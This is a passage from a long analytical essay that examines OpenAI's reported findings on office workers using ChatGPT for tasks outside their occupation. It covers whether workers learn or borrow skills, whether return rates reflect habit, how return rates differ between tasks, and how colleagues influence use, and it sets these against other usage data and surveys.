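OpenAI could check for this with its existing records. It could compare marketers and engineers who ask about software faults, then compare marketers and engineers who ask for promotional copy. In each comparison, both groups have the same task, but only one is working outside its occupation. Marketers might ask for fewer explanations than engineers whatever the subject. That would lower the outsiders' figure in the first comparison and raise it in the second, so averaging the two differences would cancel it out. If outsiders still asked for fewer explanations, the case for borrowing would be much stronger, but not conclusive,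 because engineers probably bring harder faults to ChatGPT than marketers do.

This comparison would not rule out experience either, since a marketer who has looked after a website for ten years doesn't need to ask how it works. Quite a few of the apparent outsiders may be people like this, because O*NET leaves out some of the duties that workers have. The lack of format requests counts somewhat against this explanation, because experienced people should know what format they want, but it is weak evidence without the size of the difference. A short survey could settle this more directly by asking users whether they had done the task before they had ChatGPT.

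People can also learn without asking to. ChatGPT often explains its answer whether or not the user requests it, and someone who reads five explained repairs may be able to do the sixth alone. Changes in a person's requests over time would help show whether she is learning the skill or only borrowing it. A learner's questions about a task should become more precise over the months and use more of the specialist's vocabulary, and she might eventually stop asking because she no longer needs help. A borrower's requests should stay much the same. OpenAI follows some workers from month to month, so it could make this comparison too, although a worker who stops asking may also have given up on the task.

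OpenAI's comparison, as the two news outlets describe it, covers only the user's side of the conversation. It would also help to look at the AI's side. *Working with AI*, the study of Bing Copilot, covered both the activities the AI assisted and those it performed. The same distinction would separate a marketer who repairs the form with ChatGPT's guidance from one who has ChatGPT write the repair.

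Chat records can't show what people are able to do without the chatbot, so researchers have to take it away to find out. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a randomised trial with 573 consultants who attempted data science tasks outside their skills. Those with ChatGPT scored higher on the tasks, but the researchers found no evidence that they were better at answering technical questions afterwards without it. This is what we would expect if the consultants had borrowed the chatbot's skills without learning them. But the researchers had set the tasks, and an office worker who meets the same problem every month has more reason to learn and more chances to do so.

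## Whether workers return to a new task in later months

The September report's second claim is about how often office workers return to ChatGPT with the same unfamiliar kind of problem. OpenAI writes in a heading on its web page that cross-occupation tasks "can become recurring parts of new AI workflows", and slightly more strongly in the text that they "become a regular part of how workers use AI". It supports this with two results. Returns to cross-occupation tasks made up a growing share of people's AI use between April and July, and workers who had used AI for such a task in one month were more likely than others to use it for the same task in the next.

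Both results show workers repeating tasks, but it is harder to tell whether they are forming a habit, meaning that trying a task once makes a person more likely to do it again. A worker may also return to a task because it was always part of her job, or because she uses ChatGPT for many tasks.

### Who was in the panel

The first result comes from a panel of about 6,200 workers whom OpenAI followed from month to month. Jiemian News calls them continuing participants, so OpenAI probably required each of them to use ChatGPT for work in all four months. Neither Jiemian News nor Cailian Press on 凤凰网 gives the exact rule for inclusion or the minimum number of messages.

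Following the same people keeps changes in who signed up from affecting the share, as they could have if OpenAI had compared all ChatGPT users in April with all users in July. But a panel of continuing users leaves out anyone who stopped using ChatGPT, perhaps after a bad answer to an unfamiliar question. Suppose 100 workers try a new task, 20 of them stop using ChatGPT, and 20 of the other 80 return to the task. The return rate is 25 percent among those who stayed but 20 percent among everyone who tried the task.

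The measured return rate also depends on how much of each worker's activity OpenAI examined. The whole study covers a little over 1.5 million messages. That is about 60 messages per worker per month if they all came from the panel, and fewer if the study also included people outside it. For the July report, Chin and Richmond used a random sample of messages. If the September team did the same, it missed many returns. For example, if the marketing manager at the furniture shop sends four messages about her order form every month, and the sample includes one message in ten, the chance that it includes at least one of her four is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. The data would show her returning to the task in about one month out of three, even though she returns every month.

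### The share from April to July

Cross-occupation tasks that workers had already tried made up 13.1 percent of the panel's AI work in April, 20.5 percent in May, 24.0 percent in June and 25.9 percent in July, according to Cailian Press.

Jiemian News gives the same figures for April and July but leaves out the words "already tried". In its version, all cross-occupation work almost doubled in four months, which would be a much bigger change. The Cailian Press version is more likely to be right because it fits OpenAI's heading about recurring tasks, and because a journalist shortening a report is more likely to drop a qualification than to invent one.

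The base of these percentages is less certain. "AI work" could mean all work-related messages or only the occupation-specific ones. If it means all of them, returns alone reached 25.9 percent of the panel's work-related messages. In the July sample, first attempts and returns together made up only 16.8 percent, so the panel would have to cross occupational boundaries far more than other users do. If "AI work" leaves out generic messages, the comparable figure for the July sample is 43.5 percent, and returns would be about 60 percent of all cross-occupation messages by July. The second reading seems more natural. It would also mean that returns were only about a tenth of all work-related messages, assuming the panel sends the same share of generic messages as the July sample did.

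A task's share of a worker's AI use can also rise when the worker does no more of that task. If the marketing manager sends five messages a month about the form and 33 about marketing, the form takes up 13 percent of her AI use. If she starts writing her copy unaided and her marketing messages fall to 14, the form's share rises to 26 percent, although she still sends five messages about it.

Cailian Press doesn't say how OpenAI identified workers who returned to a task in April, the first month of the study. OpenAI may have looked at messages from before April to see what each person had already tried, or it may have counted repeats within the same month. Counting repeats within the month could badly inflate the figures if the team counted single messages, since a follow-up sent ten minutes after the first question would make the task one the worker had "already tried".

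Broader task categories also produce more returns from the same messages. If the September team used the same detailed work activities as in July, a salesperson who asks for help with a flyer in April and a promotional video in June counts as returning to one task, developing promotional materials, though she may think of them as quite different jobs.

### Why the share would rise without any change in habits

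The longer researchers observe a worker, the more of her tasks they have seen before, so the share of "already tried" tasks rises even if her behavior doesn't change.

A hypothetical worker makes ten requests a month, each drawn at random from the same twenty equally likely tasks. She has no memory or preferences, so she cannot form a habit. Each request has a 95 percent chance of missing any particular task, so the chance that all ten miss it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. In the second month, then, about 40 percent of her requests should concern tasks from the first month. In the third month, after twenty earlier requests, the expected share of requests that repeat an earlier task is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. In the fourth month it is about 79 percent.

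| Month | Reported by OpenAI | Example: task seen in any earlier month | Example: task seen in the month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 13.1% | 0% | no earlier records |
| May | 20.5% | 40% | 40% |
| June | 24.0% | 64% | 40% |
| July | 25.9% | 79% | 40% |

The example's percentages are higher than OpenAI's because all of this worker's requests count, whereas real people also use ChatGPT for their own occupation. The pattern of the increases is more informative. In the example they shrink every month, from 40 points to 24 to 14, as fewer unseen tasks remain, and OpenAI's also shrink, from 7.4 points to 3.5 to 1.9.

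The example is easy to adjust so that it nearly reproduces the real figures. Suppose a fixed set of cross-occupation tasks makes up 27.9 percent of a worker's AI use every month. In April, 14.8 points of this are tasks that OpenAI has not yet seen her do, and that amount halves each month as OpenAI records more of her use. The share already tried would then be 13.1 percent in April, 20.5 in May, 24.2 in June and about 26 in July. All four are within 0.2 points of the reported figures, even though the worker does the same things in July as in April. OpenAI would need roughly one month of earlier records to produce the April figure.

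This close fit means that the rise is not evidence of a habit unless OpenAI has corrected for the growing record, and neither Cailian Press nor Jiemian News mentions a correction. The fit does not rule out a real change, because I chose three values to match four figures, and a habit that grew quickly and then levelled off would produce a similar curve.

If OpenAI sampled the messages, even tasks that workers had done for years would seem to catch on gradually. If the marketing manager sends four messages a month about web repair and one message in ten is sampled, the chance that the sample includes at least one of hers is 34 percent after one month, 57 percent after two and 72 percent after three. She might have started years ago but would appear in the data to take up the task between April and July.

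OpenAI could correct for this by looking back over the same length of time in every month. In the last column of the table, a task counts as already tried only if the worker did it the previous month, and the share stays at 40 percent. If the panel's share still rose on that measure, people really would be repeating tasks more. Publishing the panel's total crossover for each month would also help. If the total stayed the same while the already-tried part grew, returns were replacing first attempts, as must happen when the record gets longer. If the total grew too, people were using AI for more of this work than before.

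### The chance of coming back the next month

OpenAI's second result avoids the problem of the growing record because it compares each month only with the month before. Workers who used AI for a particular cross-occupation task in one month used it for that task again the next month in 23.6 percent of cases, Cailian Press reports. Similar workers with no record of the task in the first month used AI for it the next month in 8.4 percent of cases.

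Past users were nearly three times as likely to use the task in the following month, a gap of 15 percentage points. In a study of this size, chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. Random labelling errors are also very unlikely to explain it, because a random error in May would not make the same error more likely in June.

More than three quarters of the time, though, the worker did not return to the task the next month. The return rate is therefore lower than one might expect from the description of such tasks as becoming "a regular part" of people's AI use. Some workers probably did not return because they had solved the problem, since a properly fixed form does not need fixing again. Others returned in a later month. If the marketing manager asks about the form in April and again in June, she counts as not returning in May, although the April to July series would include her June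 request as a task already tried.

The 23.6 percent is also a rate per task, so the share of workers who return to at least one new task may be much higher. A worker who tries five new tasks, with an independent 23.6 percent chance of returning to each, has a 74 percent chance of returning to at least one (1 − 0.764⁵).

### Habits and lasting differences between workers

Workers who used AI for a task last month are more likely to be people who need to do that task often, and those people would probably use AI for it this month whatever they did before. Economists distinguish this kind of lasting difference between workers from state dependence, where past behaviour itself affects later behaviour. Either can make past users look more likely to return.

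Suppose 20 percent of workers use AI for a certain task with a probability of 0.5 each month, and the other 80 percent with a probability of 0.05. Every month is independent, like a new toss of the same coin, so what a worker did in May has no effect on June. Among 1,000 workers, 100 of the frequent users and 40 of the occasional users will use the task in an average month. The expected number of these 140 who use it again is:

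100 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.05 = 52, or 37 percent

Of the 860 who did not use it, 100 are frequent users who happened to skip a month and 760 are occasional users:

100 × 0.5 + 760 × 0.05 = 88, or 10 percent

Past users are more than three times as likely to use the task, even though nobody has formed a habit. If the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.04 instead, the two rates are 23.5 and 8.3 percent, almost the same as OpenAI's. Fairly ordinary-sized lasting differences are therefore enough to explain the whole gap, if OpenAI's comparison did not remove them.

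Survey evidence suggests that such differences exist. In a nationally representative US survey, Bick and colleagues found that within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers had adopted AI. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" and conclude that people who do very similar work differ substantially in whether they use AI. Their survey does not show how long these differences last.

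### What matching can remove

OpenAI tried to deal with this by comparing past users with "similar" workers, a method statisticians call matching. It involves finding people who lack the earlier use but resemble past users in other ways. Cailian Press does not report which characteristics OpenAI matched on. They could include occupation, workspace size and number of messages, all of which the company had for the July report.

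The 8.4 percent baseline is a small hint that the comparison group is unusual. In a separate comparison of colleagues' influence, the chance of using a task in the next month was only about 3 percent. The higher baseline must come from more active workers, more popular tasks or a different way of counting. Matching could produce any of these, but so could the team's other choices.

Matching on occupation would remove the part of the gap caused by marketers needing some tasks more often than lawyers do. Matching on the number of messages is just as important. If each message has a 1 percent chance of being about a certain task, someone who sends ten messages a month has about a 10 percent chance of doing that task at least once, while someone who sends 100 has a 63 percent chance. Without this match, heavy users would be overrepresented among people who had done a task before, which would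 make almost any task look habit-forming.

But matching can only use what OpenAI has recorded. It cannot pair two marketers by whether their manager has asked them to look after the website, or by whether a developer sits in the next room. In the example with frequent and occasional users, 71 percent of last month's users are frequent users, compared with 12 percent of the others. Suppose matching on occupation and volume produces a better comparison group, in which 40 percent are frequent users. Their rate would be:

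0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23 percent

The gap would fall from 27 points to 14, but the remaining 14 points would still have nothing to do with habit. The two percentages aren't enough to determine whether OpenAI's 15-point gap is a similar remainder or mostly the result of habit.

### Repetition of old duties

Even if a worker regularly used ChatGPT for a task, that would not show that the task was new to her. In July, OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told Axios that the boundaries between jobs "are likely already becoming more flexible due to AI". Repeated use might seem to strengthen his claim, because a task someone keeps doing looks more like part of her job than one she tries once.

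However, old duties missing from O*NET's list also count as crossing, and they are especially likely to recur. A marketing manager who has looked after the website for years will use ChatGPT repeatedly to fix its faults, while a colleague who tries web repair out of curiosity will probably do it once.

If half of the cross-occupation tasks in the data were old duties missing from the list, with a return rate of 35 percent, and half were new, with a return rate of 12 percent, the overall rate would be 23.5 percent, close to OpenAI's figure. Old duties would then make up 74 percent of the returns, compared with half of the first uses. These proportions are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But if old duties do recur more often, looking only at repeated tasks makes the sample worse for finding new work.

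The September data support the idea that particular workers are connected to particular tasks outside their official occupation, at least for a while. If every worker had the same chance of using AI for a given task each month, and past use made no difference, past users and non-users would have the same rate of use in the next month, but their rates differ. This matters to employers because a recurring need may justify training or a proper review process even if it isn't new.

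### How a study could detect a habit

Longer records would help most in explaining the rising share. If the random worker with twenty tasks had a year of history before the first count, only about 0.2 percent of her requests would concern a task she had never used ChatGPT for. Her share could hardly rise, so a rise in the real data after a year of history would need another explanation. OpenAI would have to limit this analysis to people who had used ChatGPT for at least a year, and they may by now be less likely to try new tasks than recent customers.

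OpenAI could also use the four months of records it already has to test whether using a task creates a habit. The test would compare workers who used a task in April but not May with workers who used it in May but not April. If workers differ only in how often they need the task, both groups should be equally likely to use it in June. In the example with frequent and occasional users, the rate is 31 percent for both. If using a task creates a habit that fades with time, the May group should have a higher rate.

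A higher rate for the May group would be evidence against fixed differences between workers as the explanation, but it would not prove that workers had formed a habit. The shop might launch a new range of tables in May and promote it for two months. A salesperson helping with the launch would ask AI for advertising copy in May and June because the launch required it, then stop when it was over. Following people for a year would show how often this kind of repeated use ends with the project.

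An experiment can account for both lasting differences and temporary projects. A company could choose half of its staff by lottery and give them a ready-made prompt for an unfamiliar task, such as checking a spreadsheet for errors, for one month only. The lottery would make the two halves alike on average, including in ways that no database records. Suppose everyone who received the prompt tried the task. With the mix of frequent and occasional users in the example, 14 percent of each half would do the task the next month if no habit had formed. If trying it had made people more likely to continue, the share would be higher in the half that received the prompt.

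Staggered access would instead show whether having ChatGPT leads people to take on other occupations' work. A firm would give ChatGPT to some teams in April and to others in July, again preferably by lottery, and compare the two groups in May and June. This would not separate the effect of a first attempt from the effect of having ChatGPT available every day. The researchers also couldn't rely on chat records, because the teams still waiting for ChatGPT would not have any.

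Researchers would need records of the work itself, such as a company's log of website faults and who dealt with each one. If a furniture shop's log began a year before the shop bought ChatGPT, it would show whether the marketing manager had taken over the repairs or had been doing them all along.

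## Which new tasks are repeated most, and whether colleagues matter

The return rate averaged 23.6 percent but varied widely between tasks. More than half of the workers who first used ChatGPT for customer communication outside their own occupation did so again the next month, compared with one in ten for legal research. Cailian Press on 凤凰网 reports the rates for six tasks, and Jiemian News gives rounded versions of three of them.

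| Cross-occupation task | Workers who returned the next month |
|---|---|
| Customer communication | 54.1% |
| Advertising or promotional copy | 44.2% |
| Marketing materials | 37.3% |
| Explaining financial information to customers | 15.0% |
| Presenting business information | 14.9% |
| Legal research | 9.9% |

These rates start from a worker's first use of ChatGPT for the task, which can only mean the first use in OpenAI's records.

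Cailian Press doesn't report how many workers tried each task. If only 100 tried each one, chance alone could move the top rate by about ten percentage points in either direction and the bottom rate by about six. The 44-point gap between customer communication and legal research is far too large for that to explain. The two tasks at 15.0 and 14.9 percent can't be meaningfully ranked against each other.

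### How often the need arises

Suppose a salesperson at the furniture shop writes to customers about their deliveries every week. Once a year, at no fixed time, he has to look up the law on returned goods. ChatGPT helps him equally with both tasks, and he uses it half the time for each.

In the month after his first use, he writes to customers about four times and uses ChatGPT half the time, so the chance that he uses it for at least one message is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 percent. The legal question has a one in twelve chance of coming up that month, and he would also take it to ChatGPT half the time, so the chance that he uses ChatGPT for it again is 1/12 × 1/2, or 4 percent. Customer messages would rank far above legal research in OpenAI's ranking, although he relies on ChatGPT equally for both.

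Differences in how often workers need each task could alone produce the whole range of reported rates. If a need arises at random, on average once every *m* months, the chance that it arises at least once in a given month is 1 − e^(−1/*m*). If workers used ChatGPT every time, customer communication would reach 54.1 percent with a need about every five and a half weeks, and marketing materials would reach 37.3 percent with a need every two months. Legal research would reach 9.9 percent with a need every nine or ten months, which is quite believable for people who aren't lawyers. On the same assumptions, 71 percent of those who tried legal research would return to it within a year.

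Some answers also stay useful longer than others. Once the salesperson knows how long customers have to return a table, he doesn't need to ask again, but he does need a new advertisement for the next sale. If few workers return to legal research, that may be partly because they already have the answer they needed.

OpenAI's public data confirm that demand is very uneven. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, the ten most common of 165 work activities made up an average of 51.1 percent of each country's classified work messages. On average, an activity in the top ten therefore attracted about 16 times as many messages as one outside it. But these figures count messages, and an activity can be common because a few people need it daily or because many people need it once a year. Only the first kind would have a high return rate.

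A fairer ranking would compare each task's return rate with the rate among similar workers who had not used ChatGPT for that task the month before. OpenAI made this comparison for all tasks together and found a baseline of 8.4 percent. If the baseline were 30 percent for customer communication and 1 percent for legal research, earlier users would be 1.8 times as likely as others to use ChatGPT for customer communication and almost ten times as likely to use it for legal research, so legal research would rank higher.

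The repeat rates for promotional copy and marketing materials may understate how often people return to marketing work, because OpenAI counts the two as separate tasks. A designer who asks for an advertisement in May and a brochure in June may not count as returning to either task.

### The cost of a mistake and the difficulty of spotting one

Cailian Press suggests that risk explains the ranking, because a marketing email is fairly safe to hand to AI, while an error in a legal or financial judgement can have serious consequences. This fits two of the three lowest rates. The third is harder to explain, since presenting business information seems less dangerous than explaining financial information to customers, yet its return rate is practically the same. Customer communication can also be risky, since a salesperson who sends a wrong promise about refunds may have to honour it.

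Selection also affects the return rates, because OpenAI calculates them only among workers who tried a task, and those who worry about legal mistakes may never ask ChatGPT a legal question. Those who do ask are probably less cautious or have easier questions, so fear of mistakes could greatly reduce first attempts with little effect on the return rate. Bad experiences can hardly explain the low return rate for legal research, because a faulty contract clause may take years to cause trouble and the study's data extend only one month ahead.

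People often confuse how easy an answer is to check with how much harm an error would do. The salesperson can tell whether an advertisement describes the table correctly by reading it, but he can't tell by reading whether a court decision supports the point ChatGPT attached to it. TriNet, which sells HR services, surveyed mostly small and midsize businesses for *AI in the Workplace* and found that 54 percent of employees were very or completely confident that they would catch AI errors. The survey asked about AI errors in general, and employees are probably less confident about work outside their own field.

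Return rates for two other tasks, financial calculations and web form repairs, would help separate these explanations. A wrong financial calculation can be expensive, but a non-specialist can often check it against known totals. A repair to a web form is easy to test by pressing the button, although a security hole may go unnoticed. If people avoid tasks they can't check, both tasks should have fairly high return rates after adjusting for frequency. If they avoid tasks where mistakes are expensive, financial calculations should have a lower return rate than repairs.

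ChatGPT may also help more with some tasks than with others, but a better model does not guarantee more use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compared 19 departments after the company released GPT-5.6 in July. The share of requests sent to the company's most capable models tended to grow faster in departments where benchmark scores for their kinds of work had improved more. The correlation was 0.34, which would account for about 12 percent of the variation between departments. With only 19 departments, the result is also consistent with no relationship.

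### Tasks that were already part of the job

The task at the top of the list is also the least likely to be new. It probably corresponds to the O*NET activity of discussing goods or services with customers, which Chin and Richmond found to be especially common among marketers in July. If marketers were already doing this every week, the 54.1 percent return rate mainly shows that they kept using ChatGPT for an existing part of their job.

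Legal research is far from what most office workers do. Return rates among the six tasks may therefore be higher for familiar tasks than for unfamiliar ones, which would make the ranking a poor guide to where AI is broadening jobs. A marketer who uses ChatGPT for legal research twice in a year, having never done any before, has changed her work more than one who uses it every month to draft her usual customer emails.

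Familiarity and frequency are hard to distinguish because the tasks people do most often tend to be the ones their employer expects of them. Of the four explanations, frequency needs the fewest assumptions and can account for the full range by itself. Existing duties very likely contribute at the top of the list. Risk and difficulty of checking may well matter at the bottom, but the six percentages provide no separate evidence for either.

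### Whether workers follow their colleagues

OpenAI also looked at whether cross-occupation tasks spread within a workplace. According to Cailian Press, where a colleague already used AI for a task, 3.1 percent of the other workers used it for that task the next month, compared with 2.5 percent where no colleague did.

The 24 percent increase is small in absolute terms, at six extra users per 1,000 workers. Even if the whole difference came from imitation, a workplace of 50 people where one person uses ChatGPT to repair the website would gain one additional user every three or four months. The gap associated with a worker's own earlier use is 15 percentage points, about 25 times as large.

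Even this small gap can arise without colleagues copying each other. If a client asks a design agency for an accessible website, the designer may ask ChatGPT about accessibility rules in May, and the account manager may ask the same question in June. A shared project can have the same effect, as when the furniture shop launches a new range and several people have to write about tables.

Management can also make workers seem to follow their colleagues. OpenAI's *B2B Signals* (2026), a set of measurements of AI use in organisations, advises companies to invest in support for adoption and to scale up practices that work. If a firm does this by training its staff to draft contracts with ChatGPT, some will try it that month and others the next. The later ones will seem to have copied their colleagues, even though they were all responding to the training. Firms also differ in how much they use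 AI. *B2B Signals* reports that companies at the 95th percentile use 3.5 times as much AI per employee as typical ones, so their staff are more likely both to have a colleague who has tried a given task and to try it themselves.

Differences in the tasks' popularity could also produce a gap. Suppose each worker has a 4 percent chance of using ChatGPT for a popular task in any month and a 1 percent chance of using it for a rare one, whatever anyone else does. For a worker with ten colleagues, the chance that at least one of them used ChatGPT for the task last month is 34 percent for the popular task and 10 percent for the rare one. Most cases in which a colleague had already used it therefore involve the popular task. If we pool the two tasks, 3.3 percent of workers with such a colleague use ChatGPT for the task the next month, compared with 2.3 percent of workers without one. This gap is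 larger than the one OpenAI found. Comparing workplaces separately for each task would remove a gap caused by popularity, but Cailian Press doesn't mention whether OpenAI did so.

Other influences could make the measured gap smaller than the true effect of seeing a colleague do the task. If the marketing manager repairs the order form, the salesperson no longer has to, so he is less likely to take up the task. OpenAI may also miss colleagues who use another chatbot, so some workplaces with no recorded user may have had one.

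The order of events can partly test whether workers copy their colleagues. If a colleague's use in June predicts a worker's use in May as well as it predicts her use in July, copying can't be the reason, because in May there was nothing to copy. This test would catch many cases where a shared client or project explains the pattern, but not a training day in June that some people acted on later. To account for that, OpenAI would need the dates of training and instructions from the firms. Reused prompts would be more direct evidence of copying. A model could check whether the second worker's request closely matches the first one's wording without anyone at OpenAI reading either. But a match could also mean that a manager gave both workers the same prompt.

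A randomized experiment would show most clearly whether colleagues matter. Researchers could train one randomly chosen person in some workplaces to do an unfamiliar task with ChatGPT, train nobody in the others, and then compare how many untrained workers in each group take up the task. Reliably detecting an effect as small as 0.6 points would require roughly 12,000 untrained workers in each group, and more if people in the same workplace behave alike.

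### OpenAI's advice to employers

OpenAI concludes that an AI strategy involves more than giving people the tools. According to Cailian Press, the researchers want companies to rethink how they divide tasks and design jobs, and which work still needs a specialist's judgement. Chin and Richmond had written in July that organisations would need clear processes for review and accountability if repeated use changed people's responsibilities.

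The advice on dividing tasks has some support, because workers do return to particular tasks outside their official occupation. A manager who doesn't know this may be paying a developer for repairs that a marketer now handles, or relying on a marketer whom nobody has trained to make them. The return rates are a reason to find out who does each task, but they don't show who should do it. Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* recommends asking employees which tasks take their time, what needs human judgement and how they correct errors, then comparing the answers with formal job descriptions. A manager could also ask when each person started doing each task, to separate new work from old duties.

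The study offers much less support for redesigning jobs. OpenAI did not measure how many hours the new tasks take, whether the results are good or what workers have stopped doing, all of which a company would want to know. Even for the most repeated task, nearly half of first-time users did not return to it the next month. The colleague comparison also does not suggest that roles are changing quickly across whole workplaces. A firm that wants more people to do a task would be unwise to wait for them to pick it up from one another.

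The advice about specialists is sensible, but it rests on the consequences of mistakes, which the study did not observe. The return rates could mislead a firm that used them to decide where to put its reviewers. Suppose the salesperson sends 50 customer messages a year with ChatGPT's help, and 2 percent contain a mistake that costs the shop $30. The expected loss is $30 a year. If he asks one legal question a year, with a 10 percent chance of an error that costs $5,000, the expected loss is $500. A lawyer's time would be far better spent on that one question, even though legal research is the task workers in OpenAI's study returned to least.

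## What other usage records and surveys show

Outsiders cannot examine OpenAI's message records, but other companies keep their own, and surveys can reach people who never use ChatGPT. The figures closest to OpenAI's come from Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and sells Computer, an agent that carries out multi-step work. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two products using 100,000 classified queries from 27 February to 27 May 2026, and found that 50 percent of Search queries and 59 percent of Computer queries were outside the user's main occupational group.

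These shares are close to OpenAI's crossover share of 43.5 percent, which excludes generic messages, but the resemblance may be a coincidence. OpenAI's users had entered a role or department when they signed up, whereas Perplexity inferred its users' occupations. If it inferred them from what people asked about, the crossing share mostly measures how varied their queries are. For example, if the furniture shop's marketing manager wrote her copy unaided and used AI only for the website, apart from one question about the newsletter, she would look like a web developer and that question would count as crossing.

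The gap between the two products is more informative, because an error in the inferred occupations would probably affect both. People need less know-how to use an agent that finishes the work than a search engine that explains it, so they may well use the agent for work further from their own field. Yang and colleagues also found that 23 percent of Computer queries involved at least one task that did not appear in the paired Search sample, often in web development, documentation or data visualisation. But people choose which product to use, so if the marketing manager already looked after the website and gave that part of her job to Computer, the gap would appear without any change in what she does.

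### How far AI has spread within occupations

Google's study covers many more people, but it measures which work tasks people use AI for rather than how workers take up new activities. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, analysed 14.7 million interactions with Gemini models from two weeks in April 2026. Their software groups similar conversations and matches each work-related group to an occupation and an O*NET task. A task counts as in use once at least 25 people worldwide have attempted it with Gemini. In 29 percent of occupations, no task reached that threshold. In the median remaining occupation, 21 percent of tasks did.

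TechInformed cautions that this figure and OpenAI's crossover share measure different kinds of breadth. Google counts each task once, however many messages involve it, while OpenAI counts messages. Google also infers the occupation from the conversation, so its data can't show when people take on tasks from other occupations. If the marketing manager asked Gemini about her broken form, Google would count her question towards a web developer's tasks. The 21 percent is therefore the share of an occupation's tasks that people bring to Gemini, and some of those people may have other jobs.

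In Google's data, an occupation with 1 percent higher median pay has over 2.5 percent more AI use, yet tasks that need low or middling expertise attract relatively more use than the most expert ones. Iscenko and colleagues take the first result to mean that high earners adopt AI the most. Both results would also make sense if many people outside well-paid professions asked about the simpler parts of that work, or if specialists gave their easier work to AI. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

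The exact level of coverage means little, because it depends on the sample and the threshold. A task that 20 people in Google's sample attempted does not count as covered, but it probably would in a sample twice as large. In Google's data, 3 percent of occupations had AI use for at least three-quarters of their tasks. That share was 4 percent in an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude and 0.4 percent in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), which uses WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

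Changes within a single data set are easier to interpret. In OpenAI's public data, the average share of work messages in the ten most common activities fell from 56.0 percent to 51.1 percent by the third quarter of 2026. People are using ChatGPT for a wider range of work, but that can happen without anyone taking on work outside their own field, for instance if more accountants start using it for accounting.

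Employers describe narrower use. TechInformed reports on a working paper by researchers at the US Census Bureau and the University of Maryland, based on a survey of firms. Among firms that used AI in at least one business function, 57 percent used it in only one to three. However, a firm's answers can miss what its staff do informally. The owner of the furniture shop might report AI use in marketing without knowing that the marketing manager also uses it to repair the website.

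### Agents and saved instructions

Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, can open files and run commands on a user's behalf. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. This evidence is separate but not independent, since it also comes from OpenAI and Richmond is one of the paper's authors.

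For this comparison, the researchers classified people as developers or non-developers by what they most often asked Codex to do, so a marketer who mainly used it to rebuild a website would count as a developer. The growth among non-developers shows that people increasingly use Codex for things other than coding, including personal projects, but the non-developer figures could leave out the kind of crossing that the September report describes.

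Job titles, which OpenAI has for some client firms, give a better idea of who the users are. The average engineer in these firms generated 26.8 percent of their combined ChatGPT and Codex output with Codex, compared with 1.9 percent for the average legal worker. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the number of weekly Codex users at its enterprise customers had grown 108-fold in legal departments and fivefold in engineering since February. A rise from two users to 216 would also be 108-fold, so the legal figure probably reflects a very small starting number more than a change in the profession. The records from the firms with job titles could provide a real test of crossover because they also label each task. Johnston and colleagues compare the mix of tasks between roles but do not calculate what share falls outside each role.

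Codex users can also save instructions for a task, such as the format of a monthly sales report, as a "skill" that the agent can reuse. In the week to 11 June, 26.6 percent of active Codex users used at least one skill, up from 5.4 percent on 1 March. Writing a skill is arguably better evidence of an intended routine than returning to a task in a chat, since few people would write reusable instructions for something they expected to do once.

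But using a skill requires much less commitment than writing one. The 26.6 percent includes people who used a built-in Codex skill, such as image generation, just once that week. Much of the growth, though, came from custom skills and from plugins, which bundle skills with other software.

The percentage also leaves out everyone who doesn't use Codex. Among workers with organisational accounts, 17.3 percent used Codex in a four-week period, and 30.4 percent of that week's Codex users used a skill. Multiplying the two suggests that only about 5 percent of organisational users use a skill in a typical week. This estimate is rough because the periods differ, but it fits OpenAI's August figures, in which 3 percent of weekly users at typical firms used skills, compared with 19 percent at the tenth of firms that generate the most AI output per user.

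None of these figures show whose work the skills are for. An engineer's checklist for reviewing code counts the same as a marketer's instructions for repairing a form.

### A survey that starts with the job

Bick and colleagues asked people their occupations instead of inferring them from messages. They used the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, in four rounds of about 5,000 respondents each between August 2025 and May 2026. The survey company's panel is not a random sample, so the researchers set targets for characteristics such as age, education and income, then weighted the answers to match the government's main labour survey. Earnings, which they had not targeted, were also close to the official figures.

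Workers named their occupation and saw the ten O*NET activities rated most important for it. They selected the activities that were part of their job, 4.7 on average, and then those for which they regularly used generative AI. The adoption rate for an activity is the share of workers doing it who regularly use AI for it. For developing marketing plans, the survey found a rate of 55 percent.

By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33 percent. Adoption was above 20 percent in four out of five occupations but above 70 percent in only about one in six. The highest rate for any single task was 61.3 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information, so Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". Even if the ChatGPT users in OpenAI's sample were typical of other users, its crossover figures describe a group that most American workers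 had not yet joined.

The survey also helps explain why, in OpenAI's September results, only 9.9 percent of outsiders who tried legal research returned to it the next month. Among surveyed workers whose jobs include researching laws and precedents, 50.1 percent regularly used AI for that task. The two percentages measure different things, but the survey figure makes it unlikely that people avoid AI for legal research simply because it is no use. Infrequent need and the difficulty of checking the answers remain more likely reasons.

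Whether workers use AI for a particular task depends more on the worker than on the task. Differences between tasks account for 11 percent of the variation, and adding differences between individual workers raises this to 44 percent. Lasting differences of this kind can be mistaken for habits in OpenAI's panel.

Bick and colleagues suspect that workers also use AI for more tasks as they gain experience, because someone who learns to use it for one task can try it on another. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation with the same number of tasks. But this difference may exist because enthusiasts started using AI earlier.

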